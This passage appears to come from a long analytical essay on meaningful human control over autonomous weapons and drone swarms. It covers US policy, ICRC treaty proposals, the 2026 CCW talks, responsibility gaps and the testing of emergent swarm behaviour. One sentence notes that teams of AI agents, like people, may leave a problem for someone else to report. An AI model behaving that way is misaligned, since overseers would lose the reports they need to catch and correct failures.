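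The duty to call off an unlawful attack is harder to meet when nobody is watching, because a change in the situation may go unnoticed. Schmitt's supporters can reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that nobody expects a gunner to recall a shell. This reply is weaker when more time passes between launch and impact. If civilians enter an area at random, once every four hours on average, the chance that someone arrives is 4% during a missile's ten-minute flight and 39% during a swarm's two-hour search. Wood accepts that precautions have to increase with the time between launch and impact, which for a swarm would mean short missions or places that civilians seldom enter.

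Schmitt's examples involve someone who was careless or criminal, so they also leave out the responsibility gap that can arise when everyone uses their drones sensibly but the drones interact in a way that causes harm.

### What American policy requires

The US military has put a version of this position into policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the system readily, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The system must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions.

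The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises American lawmakers, explains that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person has to assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the directive's revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

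Its main safeguard is a review by senior officials before the development and fielding of many autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department could still waive some of these reviews and that key terms remained ambiguous. A later law requires the Pentagon to tell U.S. congressional committees within 30 days why it granted any waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. "Appropriate" remains the hardest word to apply. It lets the department set stricter requirements for a swarm over a town than for a torpedo in the open sea, but gives outsiders no fixed standard for judging whether those requirements are too weak.

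The 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would put design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could not change them by itself.

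The memorandum speeds up the adoption of AI, but its definition of "controllable" could rule out some off-the-loop weapons. It requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does and what results, and can correct it when necessary. It doesn't specify whether they must be able to do this during a mission. If they must, a swarm out of radio contact would not qualify, but it could if commanders may instead study the recordings afterwards and correct the software before the next flight.

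*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as well as the drone that strikes them. That would bring some of the recommendation software that worries Wood under the same policy as the weapons he defends.

### Foreseeing the result without naming the target

Wood, Cummings and Schmitt all deny that a responsible person must be able to predict a system's particular actions. In one of Wood's examples, a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. The soldier needn't know how many there are or where they are parked, and so couldn't have specified each attack in advance, but can expect the weapon to hit only armoured vehicles or things very like them. For Wood, it is enough to be able to predict the outcome at this level,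 so the redundancy argument does not apply to his position.

He is less clear about how much of it he requires. He says someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently and criminally. Elsewhere he says control requires the user to be able to reasonably foresee the outcomes, which the person firing into the air can't do. The first standard is so easy to meet that it can't help anyone decide whether to authorise a swarm. The second is more useful, and a swarm would probably fail it if nobody had tested how its members interact.

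Cummings comes closer to the dilemma. In 2019 she was ready to certify a weapon that flies to a building people chose days or weeks earlier, which is close to following a script. Nobody knew how to certify the weapons that would gain most from autonomy because they would have to find moving targets themselves. But this was a limit on testing at the time, and her standard doesn't imply that it must last. A swarm could in principle choose lawful targets better than human pilots do, even if nobody could predict which vehicle it would hit or which drone would hit it.

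Where civilians and fighters mix, the case for launching a swarm depends on how often the swarm as a whole picks the wrong target. Cummings would compare that error rate with the human error rate. Wood asks for reasonable foresight but sets no maximum error rate.

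## The case for prohibiting systems whose effects cannot be predicted

Human Rights Watch, the coalition Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argue that states should agree a treaty banning outright any weapon whose effects its users can't foresee. They say that attackers without this foresight can't make the judgements the law demands of them, and that foresight is too important to leave to each commander's sense of what is reasonable.

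### Why the law needs foresight

The fullest legal version of the argument is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). In outline:

1. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors trigger each strike by matching what they detect to a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of tank. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or where and when.
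2. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and people can't hand that judgement to a machine.
3. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes.
4. Nobody can do this unless strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep down the number of possible outcomes.
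5. If people can't understand, predict or explain how a weapon works, they can't control its effects. It may then be indiscriminate by nature, and the law already forbids weapons of that kind.

The third step is demanding, but it doesn't require action-level predictability, as long as every strike open to the swarm would be lawful.

Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expected, so ignorance of a system's effects is a legal problem even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a swarm is to attack tanks parked near a market. Occasionally all the drones strike the nearest tank at once, and the combined blast would kill 40 civilians. The law sets no number, but suppose that more than three expected deaths would be excessive here. If the drones converge once in 100 attacks, the expected toll is 0.4 deaths. If they converge once in 10, it is 4. A commander who knows only that the chance lies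 somewhere between these figures can't say whether the attack is lawful.

The same reasoning weakens the common defence that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. Someone who says that a swarm would kill fewer bystanders than artillery is predicting the swarm's effects, and can't also hold that those effects are unpredictable.

### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC wants a treaty with two parts. The first would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The second would restrict all the others through:

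- limits on the types of target;
- limits on duration, area and scale;
- a rule against use where civilians or civilian objects are present;
- requirements for effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

The ban on targeting people also rests on concerns other than unpredictability. The ICRC would prohibit even a predictable weapon, such as a gun turret that fires at anyone who crosses a line. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Human Rights Watch adds that such weapons may be biased in whom they select and may violate human dignity.

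The ICRC wants to limit the weapons that remain legal to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its normal route. A weapon set to detect that type of bus could strike it after it has returned to civilian use. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

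These limits are close to what armed forces mostly do already. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC was not asking for a ban on every autonomous weapon. It worries that swarms, AI and looser practice will erode the existing limits.

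The ICRC cites two precedents, the treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies had used such lasers widely. The laser protocol supports acting early but gives little help with drafting a prohibition, because a laser built to blind people has a recognisable purpose, whereas unpredictability comes in degrees and depends partly on where the weapon is used.

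### How the word "predictable" left the draft

Governments have argued over this wording in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose member states decide by consensus. From 2024 an expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as talks went on.

| Version | On foresight | On the human role |
|---|---|---|
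| An earlier draft | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible | |
| December 2025 | Effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" by those responsible | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability restored, for operation and functioning | Human judgement and control |
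| Final report, 4 September 2026 | The four terms removed; use and anticipated effects must be capable of being understood | "Control and human judgment" |

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) dropped the word "predictable" but kept much of the idea. It prohibited the use of these weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Human Rights Watch objected in January 2026 that the four deleted qualities, which included predictability, traceability and explainability, were essential to meaningful human control. The objection has merit for the last two, which "anticipated" does not cover. If misleading messages between two drones cause them to hit a school, investigators need to reconstruct those messages, even if someone had forecast the risk accurately.

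The July draft restored all four terms. Delegates debated them again in the first week of September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the law. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones, said that any responsible user or commander must want a predictable and reliable system. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain also wanted "sufficiently", but suggested dropping "traceable" because explainability largely covered it.

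A speaker for Utrecht University said the draft already required predictability because it required users to anticipate effects. The speaker suggested spreading the four ideas through the text and having states keep operational logs, so that the substance would remain if delegates couldn't agree on the paragraph listing the ideas.

The final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, omits the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which faults Russia and the United States. The following week, In den Bosch presented the report at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated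 effects of these weapons "in different circumstances". He mentioned prohibitions without listing them, so it is unclear from his summary whether the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit was kept unchanged. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit as the Protocol requires, and the report doesn't change that, even with the word deleted. But the deletion leaves the treaty's supporters without agreed language that connects this rule to the behaviour of software.

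### Control and human judgment

Delegates spent hours on a small change in wording, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In another session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel said the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a system while it operates. Pakistan replied that leaving out "human" before "control" encourages the idea that a machine could control itself.

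The more important dispute was about what a person must be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, but that if the law calls for a new judgement when circumstances change, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

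Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander may study a swarm diligently, decide in good faith that it will behave lawfully, and still have no means to restrain it when it doesn't. Pakistan feared that this commander would count as having control under a text that required only the decision.

The ICRC said that existing law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack. This view is more permissive than the ICRC's campaign might suggest, and it allows for much of what over-the-loop control offers. The ICRC's treaty proposal would add supervision and intervention as safeguards. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria also asked delegates to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which would matter most for swarms.

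The final report's definition creates a further difficulty for groups of machines. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated". The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording may cover a loose network in which the nodes that find, confirm and strike the target change from one moment to the next. If so, a reviewer may not be able to tell in advance which combination will count as the weapon, and emergent behaviour makes it hard to say what needs testing as well as how it will perform.

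The definition also seems to leave out some attacks by swarms. According to a United Nations transcript from before the report's adoption, in den Bosch distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that people have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks objects from a category counts as autonomous. On his account, a swarm sent against one identified convoy apparently might not, even if the drones decide among themselves which truck each will hit. That is sensible if the whole convoy is a lawful target, but it would also mean that rules meant for autonomous weapons don't cover a dozen drones converging on one truck.

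### Why the November conference stopped short

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that on the last night, at about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

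The expert group has a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

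Russia had given its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It considers existing law fully applicable to these weapons, sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and thinks the weapons could reduce the harm that war does. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. This is consistent with its 2018 working papers, in which it argued that autonomy could help armed forces protect civilians and that what matters is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions.

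Turkey set out its objections on the last day of the September talks. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations and that references to control did not mean constant direct control at every phase of use. Turkey is not a party to the first Additional Protocol and did not want the report to bind it indirectly to that treaty's rules. It also opposed reading the report as obliging states to share source code or training data, and said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

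Supporters of a treaty answer that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Austria warned in September that without common rules, many differing national interpretations could undermine the law. In campaign material published in August, the ICRC (2026) also argued that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

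The objection that existing law is enough has some force against the ban on unpredictable weapons, since the ICRC derives most of that ban from existing law, but none against the ban on targeting people, which would be new. States also disagree about what existing law requires. Israel told the September session that the law requires only a lawful result, not a human determination for each use. The second step of the ICRC's argument depends on the law requiring that determination. If Israel is right, a state may use any swarm that complies with the law, though it would still need some basis for believing that the swarm will comply.

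### A graded alternative

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, also start from our ignorance of how these weapons will behave, but they propose a different kind of rule. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon and setting. They use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person picks the targets, and at the second, a person chooses from the software's suggestions. At the next three levels, the person is in the loop, on the loop, and off the loop, in that order.

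At every level of human control, people must act as a fail-safe when the weapon is about to strike unlawfully, be accountable, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions that affect people's lives. Because the weapons' behaviour is uncertain, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter levels by default. States could agree on a list of exceptions where less control still preserves all three roles. Defence against incoming missiles is an obvious candidate.

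The graded rule shifts the burden of proof to the state that wants to use a swarm. Under the ICRC's first ban, a state can insist that its swarm is predictable enough, and critics without access to the test results will struggle to show otherwise. The graded rule requires close human control of the swarm until other states accept an exception, so a government that wanted to send thirty drones after tanks with nobody choosing the targets would first have to persuade other states, including its rivals.

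But other states could block a harmless exception, just as Russia blocked the word "negotiate", and the default would bind nobody until states had agreed to a treaty containing it. The default is also hard to apply to large groups, because an operator with too many targets to approve cannot act as a real fail-safe.

### How much is enough, and who measures it

Neither "adequately" nor "sufficiently" has a numerical threshold, and a single threshold for all weapons would work badly because the acceptable error rate depends on where a weapon is used. Suppose a swarm picks an object other than the intended type in 2 of every 100 strikes. That would be acceptable in a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, since the wrong object would still be a warship. It would not be acceptable off a fishing port, where the wrong object is usually a trawler and 200 strikes would hit about four of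 them.

Australia more usefully suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement the law requires and to keep the weapon's effects lawful. The standard would then depend on the decision being made, so a commander would need better forecasts near a market than over an empty desert. Singapore added that legality depends on expected effects and doesn't require perfect prediction. That must be right, since shells also go astray. Read literally, the ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful would allow no error and rule out most weapons. But the ICRC also refers to foreseeable changes and "sufficient" understanding, which suggests a more workable standard.

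The ICRC's wording is less clear about opaque systems. A swarm might behave predictably through thousands of varied trials even though nobody could explain how its software made its choices. If the ban covers any weapon that is either unpredictable or unexplainable, it could include a good deal of modern AI. If a good trial record is enough to make a weapon legal, much depends on how closely the trials resembled the war in which it is used.

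Parties to the first Additional Protocol must review new weapons for legality, but each state currently reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret. Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews, while some parties to it have none. The December draft only encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

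Delegates also disagreed about what a good test is. Australia wanted "realistic" simulations, and Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary". Utrecht University's speaker warned that removing the word "variable" from the phrase about test environments would allow tests in too narrow a range of conditions. A state could then honestly report that its swarm was predictable after testing it only over flat, empty ground.

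Outside inspectors would find compliance harder to verify than with a mine ban. They can identify an anti-personnel mine by looking at it, but a software update could make the same thirty drones unpredictable without changing their appearance. The ban on targeting people has this problem too, because a target profile is also software. Operational logs would help investigators after an incident, provided the state kept them and agreed to hand them over.

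### Whether a swarm within limits would be legal

The ICRC names swarm technology as a danger, but its proposal doesn't prohibit swarms as such. For example, thirty drones might be limited to attacking air-defence radars on an uninhabited island for one hour, while an operator watches and can call them off. The drones divide the radars among themselves, and nobody can predict which drone will attack which radar. Every strike they could make is still lawful, and the mission stays within each of the ICRC's limits.

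Whether a ban on unpredictable weapons covers the swarm depends on what has to be predictable. The oldest wording in the table and the December draft concerned effects, and the swarm's effects are predictable. The July draft concerned "operation and functioning", and the ICRC's proposal mentions both functioning and effects. If functioning includes how the drones divide the work, the swarm might be banned even though its unpredictability harms nobody. The redundancy argument would then apply, because a swarm whose every move is predictable could follow a script. A treaty could avoid this by requiring predictability only in what affects lawfulness, such as whether the drones recognise radars, stay over the island and stop when told to.

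A critic might object that the separate ban on unpredictable weapons adds nothing, because the ICRC's limits already forbid using even an erratic swarm where there are civilians, and it can't hurt any civilians elsewhere.

Limits on a swarm's use protect people only if the swarm stays within them. Drones that lose contact may drift across a boundary, and a swarm restricted to striking radars may attack a fishing boat if one drone mistakenly reports a radar on board and the others act on the report. A state may also spend years flying an erratic swarm only over an uninhabited island and then sell it to a government that flies it over a town, and only a ban on the weapon itself would stop the sale.

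## The view that control belongs to the whole organisation of people and machines

The government that buys a swarm, the engineers who write its rules and the officer who launches it all affect what it does over a town. Several recent accounts therefore attribute control to the whole organisation rather than to one operator. On these accounts, a swarm is under control if the people, machines and procedures together respond to the right considerations and someone can answer for the result. Supervision by an operator, however close, is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions.

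### Tracking and tracing

The best-known version, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), is based on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people control their own actions well enough to deserve praise or blame. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process behind the action must be able to respond to good reasons for acting otherwise, and that the person must have taken responsibility for that process. An agoraphobic who can't go outside to help someone, despite knowing that she should, doesn't meet the first condition. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because he chose to rely on chance.

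Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both ideas to machines. Their tracking condition requires the whole system, people included, to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

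Tracking requires more than getting the right answer. The term comes from Robert Nozick, who held that people know a fact only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no errors, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A swarm with a good record may likewise be responding to something that only tends to accompany what its operators care about.

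The relevant reasons can belong to people other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that legislators wrote, whatever its passenger thinks of them. The reasons can also be bad ones. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law of war to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the commander controls the weapon and is guilty for that reason.

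This account reverses the redundancy argument. Wallach's robot blows up the makeshift hospital exactly as predicted, but it fails the tracking condition because a script can't respond to reasons that arise after launch. In a changing environment, this kind of control requires some of the adaptability that makes a machine's particular actions hard to predict.

### One rescue swarm, unwatched and watched

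Suppose thirty rescue drones lose contact behind a ridge, so nobody can redirect or stop them. Their rules make them move on from any spot a neighbouring drone has checked, stay longer over anyone who waves, and make way for helicopters. The coordinator has seen the group do all this in trials, knows where it tends to fail and has accepted responsibility for the flight. If a helicopter came over the ridge, the drones would clear its path, as the coordinator would want. The system therefore meets both conditions, at least as far as these reasons go.

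Now suppose the coordinator has a live map, a perfect link and a stop button, but the drones rank warm spots by temperature. A hiker who has lain all night in wet clothes looks cooler than a deer, so the drones keep inspecting deer, tracking heat instead of the need for rescue. The map shows thirty working drones inspecting warm spots, so the coordinator sees no reason to intervene.

Tracing may fail as well. Perhaps the engineer who wrote the ranking knows about the problem but assumes that coordinators will allow for it, while the coordinator feels fully responsible but believes the ranking shows where people are most likely to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do. The organisation contains both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no one person has both.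 A ten-minute conversation might fix this, but fixing tracking would still require new software or a rule that the coordinator checks the cooler spots by hand.

Both conditions apply to the group as well as its members. When thirty drones circle one campfire, each may be responding to a good reason, but the group is not responding to the need to search the rest of the valley.

People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on roads where cyclists have a separate lane. A rescue service could close the valley to helicopters during the flight, so the drones never have to recognise one.

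### Between governing too much and too little

Hälterlein also considers the whole organisation, but starts from what American military planners, researchers and arms manufacturers have written about swarms. He argues that designers who imitate living swarms copy their dangers along with their strengths, because the interactions that let a swarm adapt can also make it act against its mission. The swarm may wreck the mission or kill the wrong people if commanders control it too little. But too much control suppresses the adaptation they wanted or causes the behaviour they feared, as might happen if an operator sent a second order while the swarm was still turning.

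On this view, commanding a swarm means keeping its emergent behaviour within an acceptable range and adjusting that range as conditions change. Hälterlein finds an early statement of this idea in a publication from a Pentagon research programme on command. The publication held that people cannot impose control on a complex adaptive system and can only indirectly keep its behaviour within acceptable bounds.

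People and machines also influence each other. In CODE, a DARPA programme, drones were supposed to assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions, which one supervisor would approve or reject. Such a supervisor gets much of their information from the drones and determines part of what the drones do. Hälterlein describes the operator as a node in a network and calls the resulting control "more-than-human", because people and machines exercise it together. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, early enthusiasts who proposed a swarming doctrine for the US Army in a RAND Corporation study, were more cautious. They argued that someone must keep "topsight", an overview that the members of a natural swarm lack.

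Hälterlein relies on documents, many of them written by people promoting swarms, so his evidence reveals more about how planners think than about how swarms behave. He doesn't say how a commander would recognise the point between too much control and too little. He also accepts that shared control fits badly with individual responsibility, which matters a great deal in the law of war. He thinks lawyers will miss the danger if they examine only the human or only the machine, though he doesn't want them to tolerate whatever a swarm does. He leaves open what a law for the combination of human and machine would require.

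### What operators need from their organisation

Anthony Longo of Tilburg University wrote the more practical *Crisis Governance at the Joints* for a Dutch project developing drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services. The paper reviews existing research and contains no new experiments. Longo concludes that meaningful human control depends on the conditions in which people work, and that putting a human in the loop doesn't create those conditions. He would let a swarm navigate, map and search by itself within set boundaries. But he argues that people must control its purpose, those boundaries and the classifications with moral consequences, and must afterwards review what happened.

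Longo illustrates this with remote triage, in which drones help to decide which casualties should get help first. In one experiment he cites, heart rates measured from a drone had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute, and the method failed in a third of the recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected performance. If the display reduces all this to one confidence score, the operator approves a decision without seeing the doubt behind it, and the organisation's log records only the approval. If the casualty dies, the operator takes the blame. Longo calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

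Improving the display would not protect the operator if the log still recorded only approvals. Better logs would not help casualties under rubble, whom the drones can't see. Longo therefore wants the display, the procedures and the public account of a rescue to be changed together. He also wants operators and the people a swarm classifies to be able to challenge its output.

Longo criticises theories of control, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, for assuming a person who always acts deliberately and with full awareness. He prefers philosopher Maureen Sie's comparison with taking part in traffic. Competent road users don't deliberate over every movement, but they can recognise relevant reasons, and other people's praise, blame and correction improve their behaviour over time. His criticism applies better to the requirement that operators approve every action than to Santoni de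 Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which doesn't require anyone to be watching.

### The responsibility gap

Much of this work responds to a problem that Andreas Matthias named in 2004. He argued that in a growing class of cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*). Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots*. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the argument in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, and finds each option unattractive. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.

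Porter and colleagues trace the gap to a loss of causal control and a loss of knowledge. Engineers lose causal control when a system's abilities change in ways they did not determine, for example because it learns after delivery. They lose knowledge when they can't understand how the system gets from inputs to decisions. Either loss can occur without the other. A coordinator may know why the drones are gathering over a campfire but have no link through which to stop them, or may have a working stop button but not know that anything is wrong.

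Both problems are older than autonomous machines. Many people contribute to any modern machine, and most of them are far away when it acts. But safety engineers could traditionally test the first machine of a type and expect the thousandth to behave the same way. Machines that learn in use come to behave differently from one another, and it becomes hard to tell a design error from a learning error.

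Porter and colleagues note, however, that people who take too little care to find out whether their actions will cause harm may still deserve blame. If one day of group trials would have revealed the campfire problem, whoever skipped the trials can't defend themselves by calling the behaviour emergent. Blame for negligence leaves a gap in responsibility only where reasonable care would not have revealed the danger.

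Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four responsibility gaps, which Longo adopts. The table applies them to a flight in which the drones circle a campfire and miss a hiker, who dies:

| Gap | What is missing | In the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone followed a sensible procedure |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision | Nobody can tell the hiker's sister why the drones stayed at the fire |
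| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The rescue service can publish only a list of approvals |
| Active responsibility | Someone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Nobody had the job of testing the whole group |

Some philosophers deny that machines create responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp replies that meaningful control would still be needed, to ensure that the right person has it.

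### When everyone has a share

Spreading control across an organisation could widen these gaps. After an accident, designers can say they built only an early version, testers can say the system met every requirement, operators can say they followed the protocol, and lawmakers can say someone had certified the system. People in large groups often leave a problem for someone else to report, and teams of AI agents can do the same.

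In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that people in such systems can take responsibility even if they want to. She is writing about weapons in which AI proposes targets and a person still has a role. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she starts from Fischer and Ravizza, but she stresses that the decision must be the person's own. In her view, the system selects what operators see, sets their pace and influences which choices seem reasonable, so their judgement is not independent of it. It is also harder for anyone to feel the weight of a decision when it passes through more interfaces and components.

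Some of the limits she describes also affected the Patriot crews, who had too little time and too much trust in the machine. Others concern what operators can know. Experience teaches them when a machine is likely to be wrong, but frequent software updates can make that experience out of date. Operators usually know enough about a commander's training and biases to judge whether to challenge a questionable order, but they may know nothing about the data behind a machine's recommendation. If Schwarz is right, adding people to the organisation may add little judgement, because they may all see the same processed information. She still thinks "meaningful human control" is useful as a legal concept, since it preserves a minimum of human involvement.

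Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer. Their tracing condition requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility, so a hundred people who each understand a fragment of it would not be enough. This may be a lot to ask. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it is used, how quickly staff could deactivate it, whether an enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators are trained. With a swarm, the general must also understand how its members affect one another. If nobody can understand all this, the swarm is not under meaningful human control, and Schwarz would presumably agree.

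Longo would give each role as much responsibility as its ability and authority justify. Interface engineers would be responsible for how the display shows uncertainty, operators for when they intervene, commanders for the objectives and acceptable risks, and managers for training and procedures. He offers this list only as an example, but it omits the engineers who write the drones' coordination rules, and nobody on it is assigned to find out how the group behaves. As a result, none of the four roles might be responsible for emergent behaviour. An organisation could prevent this by making one person responsible for the group's behaviour and giving that person the power to ground the drones.

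Control can also be exercised above the level of any operator. On 6 May 2010 automated trading programs helped to cause a "flash crash". By Schwarz's account, it cut the Dow Jones share index by 600 points within minutes and took years to explain. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) treats the crash as a case of insufficient control and describes additional market regulation as the response. Such rules may prevent another crash, but they don't identify who should answer for the one in 2010.

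Veluwenkamp separates the worry about whether anyone is responsible from the worry about whether others can find out who it is. He proposes that tracing alone should settle responsibility, while tracking should concern only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts. Some moral reasons belong to nobody in particular. If the drones search the riverbank first because that will save the most lives, the reason applies equally to the engineer, the coordinator and the minister who paid for the drones, so knowing that the swarm tracked it does not reveal who should answer if the search goes wrong. Under his proposal, an organisation can share the work of control widely and still have a particular person who is responsible.

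### Whether anyone can check tracking

The word "verifiably" in the tracking condition looks awkward for a group whose members' moves nobody can predict. But testers don't have to predict them. They can simulate pairs of flights that differ in only one morally relevant fact and compare how often the group gives the right response. For a fact F and a response R, the difference is

D = P(R | F) − P(R | not F)

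Suppose the drones should leave the valley floor when a rescue helicopter arrives. If the floor is clear of drones in 97 of 100 flights with a helicopter and in 4 of 100 without one, D is 0.97 − 0.04 = 0.93, regardless of which drones move or where they go. If the drones never visited the valley floor, it would be clear in every flight and D would be zero. They would not endanger the helicopter, but they would not be responding to it either, and they would never reach hikers on the valley floor.

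Such tests find only the failures that testers think to look for. A tester who never showed the wolf detector a husky in the snow would have rated it excellent. Facts can also combine, twenty yes-or-no facts in about a million ways and forty in about a trillion. In a swarm, the response to one fact may depend on what the group is doing. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a swarm that flies in formation across open space, forms a line to pass through a narrow corridor and then spreads out again. Drones that make way for a helicopter in open formation might block one another in the line, so testers would have to repeat each pair of flights in both arrangements. The paper calls understanding and regulating the step from individual to group behaviour a central challenge.

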